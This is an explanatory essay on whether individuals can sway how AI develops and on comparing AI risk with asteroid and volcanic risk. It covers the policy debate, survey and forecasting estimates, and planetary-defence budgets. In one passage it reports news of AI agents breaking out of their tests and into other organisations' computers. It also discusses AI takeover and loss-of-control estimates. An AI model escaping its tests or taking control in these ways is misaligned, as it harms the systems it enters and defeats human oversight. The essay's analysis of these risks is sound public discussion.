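# Whether individuals can influence AI development, and how to rank AI risk against asteroid and volcano risk

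## The argument that individuals are powerless over AI, and the reply

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and some of the people who run them say it could end in disaster. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Basu includes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among them. An asteroid strike or a very large volcanic eruption could also cause a global catastrophe, a disaster that kills a large number of people worldwide but from which humanity can recover. All three dangers carry some existential risk too, which is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Someone with a free evening a week, a thousand dollars a year or a vote has to decide which of them to use it on. One objection to choosing AI is that a few executives and officials decide how it develops, so nobody else's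 effort counts.

"AI risk" here covers three dangers. Loss of control means AI systems act against their builders' intentions and the builders cannot stop them. Misuse means terrorists, criminals or hostile states use AI to make weapons. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, named these two as her main worries in an interview for The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*, giving a new pathogen and an attack on the electricity grid as examples of misuse. The third danger is a seizure of power, in which the AI does exactly what its owner orders and the owner wants to rule. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) gives the example of a system perfectly obedient to a dictator or a military commander. The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Making AI reliably obedient, for example, reduces the danger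 of losing control but gives a would-be dictator a better tool.

AI risk is usually compared with asteroids and volcanoes because they can do harm on the same scale but are much simpler. Craters and ash deposits record how often impacts and eruptions happen, and nobody profits from them or races a rival to cause them. AI risk has only a short record, human choices drive it, and large sums of money push in both directions.

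### The sceptical argument

Put as premises, the case for spending one's effort elsewhere runs like this:

1. A few companies, together with the governments of the United States and China, decide how frontier AI develops.
2. Competition drives all of them, so none can afford to slow down alone.
3. One more vote, letter or donation does not change what they do.
4. Effort that changes nothing is wasted, however grave the danger.

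Therefore a person who wants to make catastrophe less likely should work on something else, such as asteroids or volcanoes.

Many people who worry about AI would agree with the opening premise. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in a Daily Maverick column in February 2026, says that "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people". Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that in the autumn of 2026 the heads of the frontier companies met President Trump in Washington and signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a joint safety body based on the US financial industry's self-regulator, but without the federal agency oversight that regulator has.

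Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among the companies and one between the superpowers, limited only by money and physics. Basu uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why competitors keep racing. Suppose that two firms would both be better off if both slowed down. Each still does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, so both press ahead and end up worse off. A company can therefore see the danger and still conclude that it must not slow down. Sharma and Monalisa draw this lesson from a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* The same logic applies between countries. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, wants stronger regulation but says in GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026) that the race with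 China makes slowing down harder.

The claim that individuals are powerless over AI usually appears as an aside. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that when it comes to changing the course of AI development, "most of us can't do anything at all", although it then calls for a broader movement. The article also describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, which gives the remark some support.

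*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the most thorough case that people are powerless over AI. It compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley whatever barriers people put in its way. It argues that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, somebody soon takes the next step. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

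Barnett and his colleagues address the technologies that societies have held back. They argue that countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the attempt collapsed within five years. They accept human cloning as a real but weak counterexample, since cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expect AI to raise output quickly in almost every field, so a country that abstained would fall behind the rest.

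This is a stronger claim than the opening premise, and it partly contradicts it. Harris thinks six people are steering AI, whereas Barnett and colleagues think nobody is, so that even a chief executive with a guilty conscience is as powerless as a voter. But their essay is about whether society can forgo full automation altogether, and they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Delay and regulation are most of what a person worried about catastrophe could campaign for, so that person would still have plenty to do even if full automation is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues also have a stake in the conclusion. They published the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and it ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

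Drago's *Technocalvinism* disputes the determinism itself, arguing that people can choose which technologies to speed up relative to others. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *water above the ocean*, accepts much of the determinism but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that governments have less reason to treat their citizens well once they no longer need their labour. Deciding whether competition makes AI's course unalterable requires evidence about what further work achieves, not just the argument's premises.

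### The reply

The reply is also a chain:

1. Governments can alter the course of AI.
2. Governments respond to what the public treats as a priority.
3. Individuals change what the public treats as a priority.

Therefore individuals can influence the course of AI.

Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser under President Obama, argues in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026) that powerlessness over AI is an illusion. He describes a circle of excuses in which the companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government says that the market sets the pace, and both point to China. Rhodes replies that the means of control are familiar: standardised safety tests before release, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and outright bans on some uses. If governments will not act, he wants the companies to agree to pause or slow down markedly. He acknowledges that American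 regulation requires the American government to act, and that Trump opposes such regulation.

Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, completes the argument with a case for government power that starts from the concentration the sceptics complain of. He works for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact and encourages them to work on AI risk, so he has a stake too. He writes that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI, and that the work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and are housed in enormous buildings at known locations. The Progressive adds that those buildings need land, permits and grid connections, which the public can withhold. This concentration makes the industry far easier to regulate than one spread across ten thousand small workshops.

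On China, Wiblin suggests that the United States could first share the technical evidence that had persuaded it to be careful, then offer concessions, then make threats, and as a last resort sabotage Chinese projects. He makes all of this conditional on the US government putting AI risk at or near the top of its priorities, which he says it does not do now.

This is why Wiblin emphasizes public opinion. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few of them rank it among the most important issues. He says politicians fear public opinion, and especially fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. Individuals can influence public opinion because people learn which opinions are reasonable from others they trust. He therefore asks readers to talk to friends and colleagues, post their views and contact their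 representatives.

This last step has the weakest support. Wiblin points to a large shift in attitudes as more people have spoken up, but over the same months the news widely covered AI agents breaking out of their tests and into other organisations' computers. Conversation may have caused the shift, or it may have been mostly due to these incidents. Wiblin himself expects further incidents to cause sudden jumps in concern. He also reports that networks of automated accounts post against AI regulation, and infers that whoever pays for them thinks visible opinion is worth faking. But the funders' belief doesn't establish that visible opinion has an effect.

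### Three questions inside the dispute

Wiblin says that each person has a modest effect while the public as a whole could have an enormous one, probably larger than that of the AI companies. A sceptic can agree with every word and still stay at home. The two sides often talk past each other because they run together three questions:

- Does the public as a whole influence how AI develops?
- Does one more person add to that influence?
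- Does the influence make AI safer?

Austin argues that the public has no say over AI because policy does not match the polls. He cites polls in which 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation, 63% favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if they slowed progress. Instead, Americans got a voluntary accord that autumn. Wiblin would reply that the public has not yet made its votes depend on AI policy.

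The congressional elections of November 2026 only partly tested that idea. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most significant driver of the backlash that gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat backed a strong AI bill, an override could need as many as 40 Republicans in the House and would need 11 in the Senate. Voters can evidently replace a Congress, but other issues apparently mattered more to them than AI, and a binding law on frontier AI is still some way off.

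A person's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person's action. A public that moves governments might do so just as well with one member fewer, and somebody else may have been ready to do the same job. The effect varies a great deal from person to person. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported specific openings for mathematicians, employees of AI companies and founders of new organisations. For everyone else, the blog's *Open Thread 451* has what Alexander calls a "boring boilerplate list": writing to a representative, joining a protest group, pledging to march and donating. He admits that he is still looking for a good answer. Small donors can sometimes give where a billionaire's foundation cannot, because some political candidates cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money.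 A single vote may still have value despite its tiny chance of deciding a result.

Individuals can also have influence without getting the result they want. In *The Flood*, Leicht thinks that political money from people who care about AI safety could help a great deal, but that it will provoke a backlash if it flows too narrowly and too visibly. He reports that high-profile spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject. Wiblin warns that a bill in Congress diluted enough to survive a veto might no longer be much use. Barnett and his colleagues would object to the goal itself, since they expect full automation to bring medical cures that every year of delay postpones.

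### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Even if all three answers are yes, someone with a free evening or a thousand dollars still has to choose between AI risk, asteroids and volcanoes, and comparing them requires a common measure. The obvious candidate is the good that one extra dollar does (its marginal effect), as opposed to the average good per dollar so far. This is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three factors that are easier to think about separately.

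Importance is how much good would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem, and so how large a percentage increase one more dollar makes. With units attached, the product is:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

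"% of problem solved" is the denominator in the first bracket and the numerator in the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" also cancels between the second and third brackets, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

In a hypothetical district, bad wells cause 200 illnesses a year and the council spends $100,000 a year on repairs. Engineers think 10% more money would prevent 2% of the illnesses.

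- Importance: 200 illnesses over 100% of the problem, or 2 illnesses for each 1% solved.
- Tractability: 2% solved for a 10% increase, or 0.2% solved for each 1% increase.
- Neglectedness: $1,000 buys a 1% increase, so one dollar buys 0.001%.

Multiplying the three factors, 2 × 0.2 × 0.001, gives 0.0004 illnesses prevented per dollar, or one for every $2,500. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since an extra $10,000 prevents 2% of 200 illnesses, which is four. If the council were already spending $1 million and the other two factors stayed the same, preventing one illness would cost $25,000.

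Writing this in symbols shows why the split works. Let V be the good from solving the whole problem, r the resources now going to it, and p(r) the share of the problem that those resources solve. The next dollar does V × p′(r) of good, where p′(r) is the extra share solved per extra dollar. Multiplying and dividing by r gives V × [r × p′(r)] × (1/r), which is importance times tractability times neglectedness. Anyone who can estimate p′(r) directly doesn't need the split, but for most large problems nobody can.

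Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it switched in 2017 from scoring solvability by qualitative judgement to asking what share of a problem a doubling of resources would solve. That share might be 10% to 100% for an easy problem and 1% for a stubborn one. The scores remain rough, and Effective Altruism Concepts' *three factor framework for focus area selection* repeats 80,000 Hours' advice to treat the results with caution.

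All three factors must describe the same problem, and a narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one. "Finding the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit" will look more tractable than "AI risk" partly because it is more narrowly defined. A fair comparison sets it against an equally specific piece of work on AI.

In these terms, the sceptical argument is that tractability is zero for anyone outside the companies and governments, so their work has no value however important the problem is. If tractability is merely very small, the danger may be large enough to outweigh that. But a figure above zero isn't enough to support the reply, since an extra dollar or hour also does some good when it goes to asteroids or volcanoes. And if Leicht's backlash comes, tractability is below zero for some kinds of AI work, which then do more harm the larger the danger is.

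## How to estimate the size of each risk

A catastrophe's importance is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Two people who agree about every probability can still rank the dangers differently if they count different losses.

### Choosing what to measure

Suppose that hazard A has a 10% chance of killing 10 million people this century, and hazard B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 1 million expected deaths for A and 80,000 for B, so A is over twelve times worse by this measure. B ranks first by probability of extinction, because A wouldn't cause extinction.

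Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s for singling out extinction because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later, whereas humanity might recover from a catastrophe that left even a few survivors. Someone who gives those later lives much weight will worry more about B, while someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today should use expected deaths.

A collapse of civilisation falls somewhere between the two. Let w be the long-run loss from a collapse as a share of the loss from extinction. The long-run risk is then roughly:

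P(extinction) + w × P(collapse without extinction)

If survivors nearly always rebuild, w is close to zero. The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom expect a full recovery in most cases. Other researchers are less hopeful, and no global civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is no direct data. Even if w is only 0.1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse adds as much long-run risk as a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction.

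### Asteroids

Telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times, and software picks out the points that move against the stars. Astronomers calculate each object's orbit from repeated sightings and roughly estimate its size from its brightness. To estimate how many objects they have missed, they check what share of those found in a new sweep were already in the catalogue. If 95 of 100 large asteroids were, the catalogue contains about 95% of large asteroids.

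About 1,000 near-Earth asteroids are wider than 1 km, and each has on average about a 1 in 500 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given year, which works out to about one impact every 500,000 years. Geologists can check this estimate separately by dating a surface, counting its craters of each size, and dividing the counts by the surface's age and area. The Moon has a better crater record than the Earth, where erosion and moving plates have erased most craters.

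*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists published estimates that asteroids at least 1 km wide hit Earth once every 500,000 years and those at least 5 km wide once every 6 million years. These rates imply a chance per century of 1 in 5,000 for the first group and 1 in 60,000 for the second.

These are averages over all centuries, but the risk in the coming one is lower. Astronomers have traced the orbits of about 95% of the asteroids wider than 1 km, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth. Only the undiscovered 5% still pose a risk, which cuts the estimate from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Ord's figure in *The Precipice* (2020) is 1 in 120,000. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to rule out because they arrive with little warning.

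Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000,000. The Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* gives the same figure for extinction by impact before 2100. Ord asks readers to treat his numbers as orders of magnitude, which could easily be three times too high or too low. Combined with his estimate of the chance that an asteroid wider than 1 km hits Earth, his figure for asteroid risk implies about a one in eight chance that such an impact would end humanity's prospects.

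The evidence for that last step is much weaker than the evidence for the frequencies. The asteroid that made the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago, and probably killed off the dinosaurs, was about 10 km wide. Some researchers think a few human populations would survive even a repeat of that impact. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues cite work that places the impact of a 1 km asteroid below the threshold for a global catastrophe. The same work suggests that impacts large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years.

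### Volcanoes

Volcanologists measure an eruption's magnitude by the mass it throws out, and each step up the scale means ten times as much mass. A magnitude 8 eruption, or super-eruption, expels at least a trillion tonnes. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, was a magnitude 7.

Geologists can miss an old eruption if later deposits or the sea cover its ash. Ice sheets keep a more complete record. A large eruption lifts sulphur gas into the stratosphere, where it turns into droplets of sulphate that spread around the world. Some of the sulphate falls with the snow on Greenland and Antarctica, which builds up in layers that scientists can date. A spike of sulphur in a layer marks an eruption, even if nobody knows which volcano caused it.

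Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani used this record in a 2022 article in *Nature*. According to the University of Cambridge, where Mani works, the record covers 97 large eruptions over 60,000 years, and scientists know the locations of only a handful. Cassidy and Mani estimate one magnitude 7 eruption every 625 years, twice the rate previously estimated. That is 0.16 eruptions per century, or about a 1 in 6 chance (nearer 15% after allowing for centuries with more than one). Converting sulphur to magnitude adds some error because magmas differ in sulphur content. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* gives an average gap of no more than a few hundred years between eruptions of this size, which would put the chance closer to 1 in 3.

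Mani says such an eruption is hundreds of times more likely than the impact of a 1 km asteroid, which would affect the climate in a similar way. This is consistent with the annual probabilities, which are 1 in 625 for the eruption and 1 in 500,000 for the impact, a ratio of 800. Now that surveys have ruled out impacts by most large asteroids, the ratio for the coming century is more like 20,000.

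The number of people a magnitude 7 eruption would kill today is much less certain. According to the Cambridge account of Tambora, 100,000 people died locally and average global temperatures fell by a degree, followed by crop failures, famine and epidemics. Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of work on catastrophic risks, starts from a database figure of 71,000 deaths and triples it to allow for effects elsewhere, which gives 0.02% of the people then alive. The same share of 8 billion is 1.6 million, and a 16% chance of losing 1.6 million people is about 260,000 expected deaths per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids gives 8,000 expected deaths, even if every such catastrophe kills everyone. Magnitude 7 eruptions are therefore about thirty times worse than extinction-level impacts by expected deaths, but they add almost nothing to the probability of extinction.

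Grilo thinks 0.02% is too high for a modern eruption because the world is richer, and he notes that the death rate from malnutrition fell by 78% between 1990 and 2019. Cassidy thinks modern societies may be more fragile because much of the world's grain comes from a few regions and governments facing shortages might ban exports. Grilo concedes that the malnutrition trend is evidence about small food shocks, and nobody has observed how today's food trade responds to a very large one.

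#### Super-eruptions and the chance of extinction

Estimates of how often magnitude 8 eruptions happen have changed even more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one estimate of 1.1 million years between such eruptions and a later one of 17,000 years, which would make them about 65 times as frequent. At 17,000 years, the chance per century is about 1 in 170. Another recent estimate is 14,000 years. The last eruption of this size was in New Zealand roughly 26,000 years ago.

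These eruptions rarely, if ever, threaten the species. The strongest evidence that one could came from Toba, in Sumatra, which erupted about 74,000 years ago and threw out about ten times the minimum amount of material for a magnitude 8 eruption. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) reports a hypothesis, which it calls speculative, that Toba cut the human population to about 1,000. Newer evidence mostly counts against this. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and sediment from Lake Malawi shows no severe volcanic winter in East Africa. Most other great apes show no genetic bottleneck from that time. A climate model published in 2021 puts the cooling in the inhabited parts of Africa below 4 °C, whereas earlier modelling put global cooling at 8 to 17 °C. The climate records average over decades, so they could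 miss a short catastrophe followed by a quick recovery.

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a super-eruption at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundred times his figure for asteroids. Grilo argues that the super-eruption estimate is far too high, based on climate modelling by McGraw and colleagues (2024) in which cooling levels off as eruptions get bigger. More sulphur in the stratosphere forms larger droplets, which reflect less sunlight for their mass and fall out sooner. Under the modellers' preferred assumptions, cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C however large the eruption, though it can reach 5 °C under their most pessimistic ones.

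Grilo uses the pessimistic version. He puts the annual chance of an eruption that cools the Earth by at least 5 °C at 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the annual chance of extinction at 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. That extinction risk is about 1 in 300 billion per century, or 30 million times lower than Ord's figure. The two annual figures imply a one in a million chance that humanity would die out after such cooling, and most of the gap with Ord comes from that guess. If such cooling always caused extinction, the risk would be about 1 in 300,000 per century.

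Cassidy replied that Grilo had taken one precise number from one new paper. Tree rings suggest that summers in the northern hemisphere cooled by more than 1.5 °C after an eruption around the year 540, which was much smaller than a super-eruption. The models also leave out water vapour, halogens and the way that large eruptions come in pulses. Grilo answered that he had already allowed for 5 °C of cooling. Cassidy agreed that the risk of extinction is very low, and said that an eruption would never be the sole cause. He worries that it would leave societies weaker when another disaster struck. They disagree less about extinction than about how much weight to give to lesser harms.

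### What humanity's survival shows

The length of time humanity has survived limits how high the total extinction risk from natural dangers can plausibly be, including dangers nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant annual extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million if the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, and about one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000.

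Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual extinction risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the calculation starts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the second limit becomes 1 in 870,000, or 1 in 8,700 per century. These calculations give the probability that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were high. They don't give the probability that the risk is high, so a person who began almost certain that it was could still be unconvinced. But the fossils of other species also support a low figure. The highest estimate the paper cites for a typical mammal is an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000.

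An obvious objection, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, is that no observer can find that its own species has died out, so every observer sees a record of survival however dangerous the world is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* argues that this leads people to underestimate the risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this effect could make. In their simplest model, science arises by chance at some point in a species' history. If extinction were common, nearly all of the few species that developed science would have done so early, and so would have a short past. A long past is therefore still evidence of low risk, and correcting for the effect less than doubles the limits. The correction is much larger only if science almost never arises early, and they think it is unrealistic to be confident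 of that. Some African communities, for example, were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that no correction is needed. If a Martian, safe from every danger on Earth, learned that humans have lasted 200,000 years, she would rightly take this as evidence that their risk of extinction is low. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence, even though no human could have found a different record. Thomas argues that people who apply the correction take for granted that humans survived long enough to do science, and count only what the rest of the record adds. That survival is itself evidence of low risk, and including it restores the original limits. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute how to reason about one's own existence, but the dispute makes little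 practical difference here, because the limits either stay the same or, on all but extreme assumptions, less than double.

A more damaging criticism is that the limit covers only extinction, and only from hazards that have not grown. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, so most of the record comes from people who had no harvests, power grids or supply chains to lose, and who could have survived many disasters that would wreck a modern economy. Natural events can also set off human disasters. Armed forces reacted in some way to at least seven asteroid impacts between 1990 and 2018, and in a crisis an officer might mistake a small impact for a nuclear attack. On the other hand, far more people are alive today, and they are spread over far more of the planet. Human survival so far is therefore good evidence against extinction by asteroid or volcano, but poor evidence about the risk of collapse.

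### AI

Humanity's long survival cannot be used to estimate AI risk, because AI did not exist for nearly all of that time. Applying the survival formula to the four years since ChatGPT's release rules out only annual risks above about 44%, at the same one-in-ten level. Even this bound assumes that the risk stays constant as the systems grow more capable. Estimates of AI risk therefore depend on argument and expert judgement.

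Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI within a century at about 1 in 10. He mainly means AI systems that seize control of the future. It is unclear whether his figure also includes misuse, or a ruler who uses an obedient AI system to take power. Three surveys show how much other people's estimates vary.

The most worried respondents are people who already work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause without mentioning AI, so 25% is an upper limit on how much risk the typical respondent thinks AI adds.

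It also combines outcomes with very different death tolls. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of humanity losing control, and added that such a future might still have value. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. By his estimates, a 25% chance of takeover means about a 6% chance of extinction and about a billion expected deaths.

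AI researchers as a whole are less worried, but still concerned. In autumn 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI collected responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI in general was 5%. A different group, asked about the same outcome arising from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways the first outcome could happen, so its probability cannot be higher, and some of these answers must reflect the wording more than a settled belief.

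The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, compared the forecasts of 80 experts with those of 89 superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting nearer-term events. The participants made individual forecasts, then debated them in teams and tried to persuade one another. They gave separate forecasts for extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

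The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were 12% and 2.1%. Debate did little to close the gap. The middle 90% of forecasts for extinction by AI, across both groups together, ran from about 1 in 1,000,000 to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. All the forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT.

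#### Why the answers differ so much

This is partly because of who answers. People who think AI is probably safe rarely make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, so a survey of leaders in existential risk overstates how concerned experts in general are. One critic of the 2026 survey said the invitations had also favoured a single school of thought, and that attendees had received essays by its prominent members to read. The organisers accepted the point about the invitations but thought many people had answered before reading the essays.

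Other groups have biases too. AI researchers chose to build the technology, and most earn their living from it. Superforecasters have no such stake, but they earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

Estimates from people in the same tournament differed by more than five orders of magnitude, which selection cannot explain. A fuller explanation is that a forecaster has to judge whether companies will build systems able to overpower humanity, whether those systems will act against people's interests, and whether every attempt to stop them will fail. Giving each step a 70% chance produces an estimate of 34%, while giving each step 5% produces 1 in 8,000. For asteroids, a count of objects in the sky would soon show that one of these estimates was wrong, but no such count exists for AI.

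The method of combining people's estimates matters almost as much as the choice of whom to ask. The ordinary average of 37% and 1 in 1,000,000 is about 18%. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.06%, or 300 times lower. Expected-value calculations normally use the ordinary average, which a few very worried people can dominate. The median avoids this, but it doesn't reflect how high the most worried people's estimates are.

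In the table, the natural risks are chances per century. The AI risks are chances by 2100, except for Ord's figure, which covers the next hundred years, and the AI researchers' medians, which come from questions with no deadline. The middle value for extinction by eruption comes from a cautious reading of Grilo's own figures that treats every cooling of 5 °C as fatal. That value is close to the chance per century of a flood basalt, a lava outpouring that lasts many thousands of years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues link flood basalts to past mass extinctions and cite a frequency of one every 32 million years.

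| Outcome | Low | Middle | High | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by asteroid or comet | 1 in 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 120,000 | Sky surveys and craters for frequency, judgement for deadliness. Low: only impacts that disrupt photosynthesis are fatal, and 5% of those asteroids are undiscovered. Middle: Ord. High: every impact over 1 km is fatal |
| Magnitude 7 eruption | 1 in 12 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | Physical record. Low: estimates before the recent ice-core work. Middle: Cassidy and Mani. High: a return period of 300 years, based on *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* |
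| Magnitude 8 eruption | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 140 | Physical record, with few events. Return periods of 1.1 million, 17,000 and 14,000 years |
| Extinction by eruption | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Climate models and judgement. Low: Grilo. Middle: every cooling of 5 °C is fatal. High: Ord, who includes permanent collapse |
| Extinction by AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% to 3% | 37% | Judgement only. Low and high: the ends of the middle 90% of tournament forecasts. Middle: medians of superforecasters and AI experts |
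| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | 5% | 10% | 25% | Judgement only. Low: AI researchers' median. Middle: Ord, and researchers asked about loss of control. High: the summit median, which covers all causes |

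## How to count what is already being done

An extra dollar may do little good even against a very likely catastrophe if other people have already paid for the best work. Funders who can tell which projects are best pay for those first. In the district with the bad wells, the council would start with the well that made the most people ill, and $1,000 spent on the twentieth repair would prevent far less illness than $1,000 spent on the first. Economists call this diminishing returns, which is why the framework includes neglectedness.

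### Diminishing returns in numbers

The usual model is logarithmic, so each doubling of spending solves the same additional share of the problem. In the earlier notation, p(r) = k × ln(r) + c, where c is a constant.

Suppose each doubling of funding solves another 5% of the problem. Then k is 5% divided by ln 2, or about 7.2%. If the problem already receives $10 million a year, an extra $1 million solves 7.2% × ln(1.1), or 0.69% of it. If it already receives $1 billion a year, the same $1 million solves 7.2% × ln(1.001), or 0.0072%, about 95 times less.

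The slope of this curve, p′(r), is k/r. Tractability is r × p′(r), so on this curve it equals k at every level of spending, and existing budgets affect the value of the next dollar only through neglectedness (1/r). If two problems have the same k and one receives a hundred times as much money, the better-funded problem must be a hundred times as important for the next dollar to do equal good.

The model is a rule of thumb, and it fails at the extremes. It implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable and that enough money would solve more than 100% of the problem. It can also mislead at funding levels in between.

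Some projects achieve nothing until they are finished. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to the Earth's). It will find none until it is in orbit, so the last part of its budget matters more than the first. Spending too slowly can also raise the total cost. According to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, a shortage of funds forced NASA to replan the telescope. Its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its launch slipped from 2026 to 2028.

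A field can also be too small to use money well, because new researchers need supervisors and new organisations need people who can run them. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a summary of more than 25 conversations from around February 2024, mostly with senior people working on catastrophic risk, describes an influx of junior people into AI safety. It suggests that the main shortage might again be people to mentor and manage them. In such a field, funding to train the first managers may achieve little immediately but make later funding more effective.

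Finally, a problem may be neglected because it is hopeless. Hardly anyone pays for research into predicting the exact date of an eruption centuries ahead, presumably because nobody knows how to do it. A small budget alone therefore doesn't show whether funders have overlooked a good opportunity or the problem is hopeless.

### Asteroids

In its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), NASA requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress gave the telescope $300.0 million in the 2026 spending bill, according to Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). If the rest of planetary defence received what NASA requested, the 2026 total is about $338 million.

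Most of this cost is temporary. Without the telescope, the 2026 request is $37.9 million, close to the $41 million that NASA's programme for finding and tracking near-Earth objects had in 2025. In the same budget document, planned spending on all planetary defence is $346.3 million the following year and $81.0 million the year after, as the telescope nears completion.

NASA's 2027 budget was still unsettled in mid-November 2026. The White House had asked for a 46% cut to the agency's science budget but kept funding the NEO Surveyor telescope (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). In May the House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). The Senate's version came out on 12 November, and the full House had not yet passed its own (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes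 $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

NASA's budget line for planetary defence omits some relevant work. In 2026, Congress gave $20 million to OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft due to study the asteroid Apophis after it passes close to Earth in 2029. NASA pays for that mission from another part of its budget, although the findings would help planetary defence. Other American agencies and other countries also contribute.

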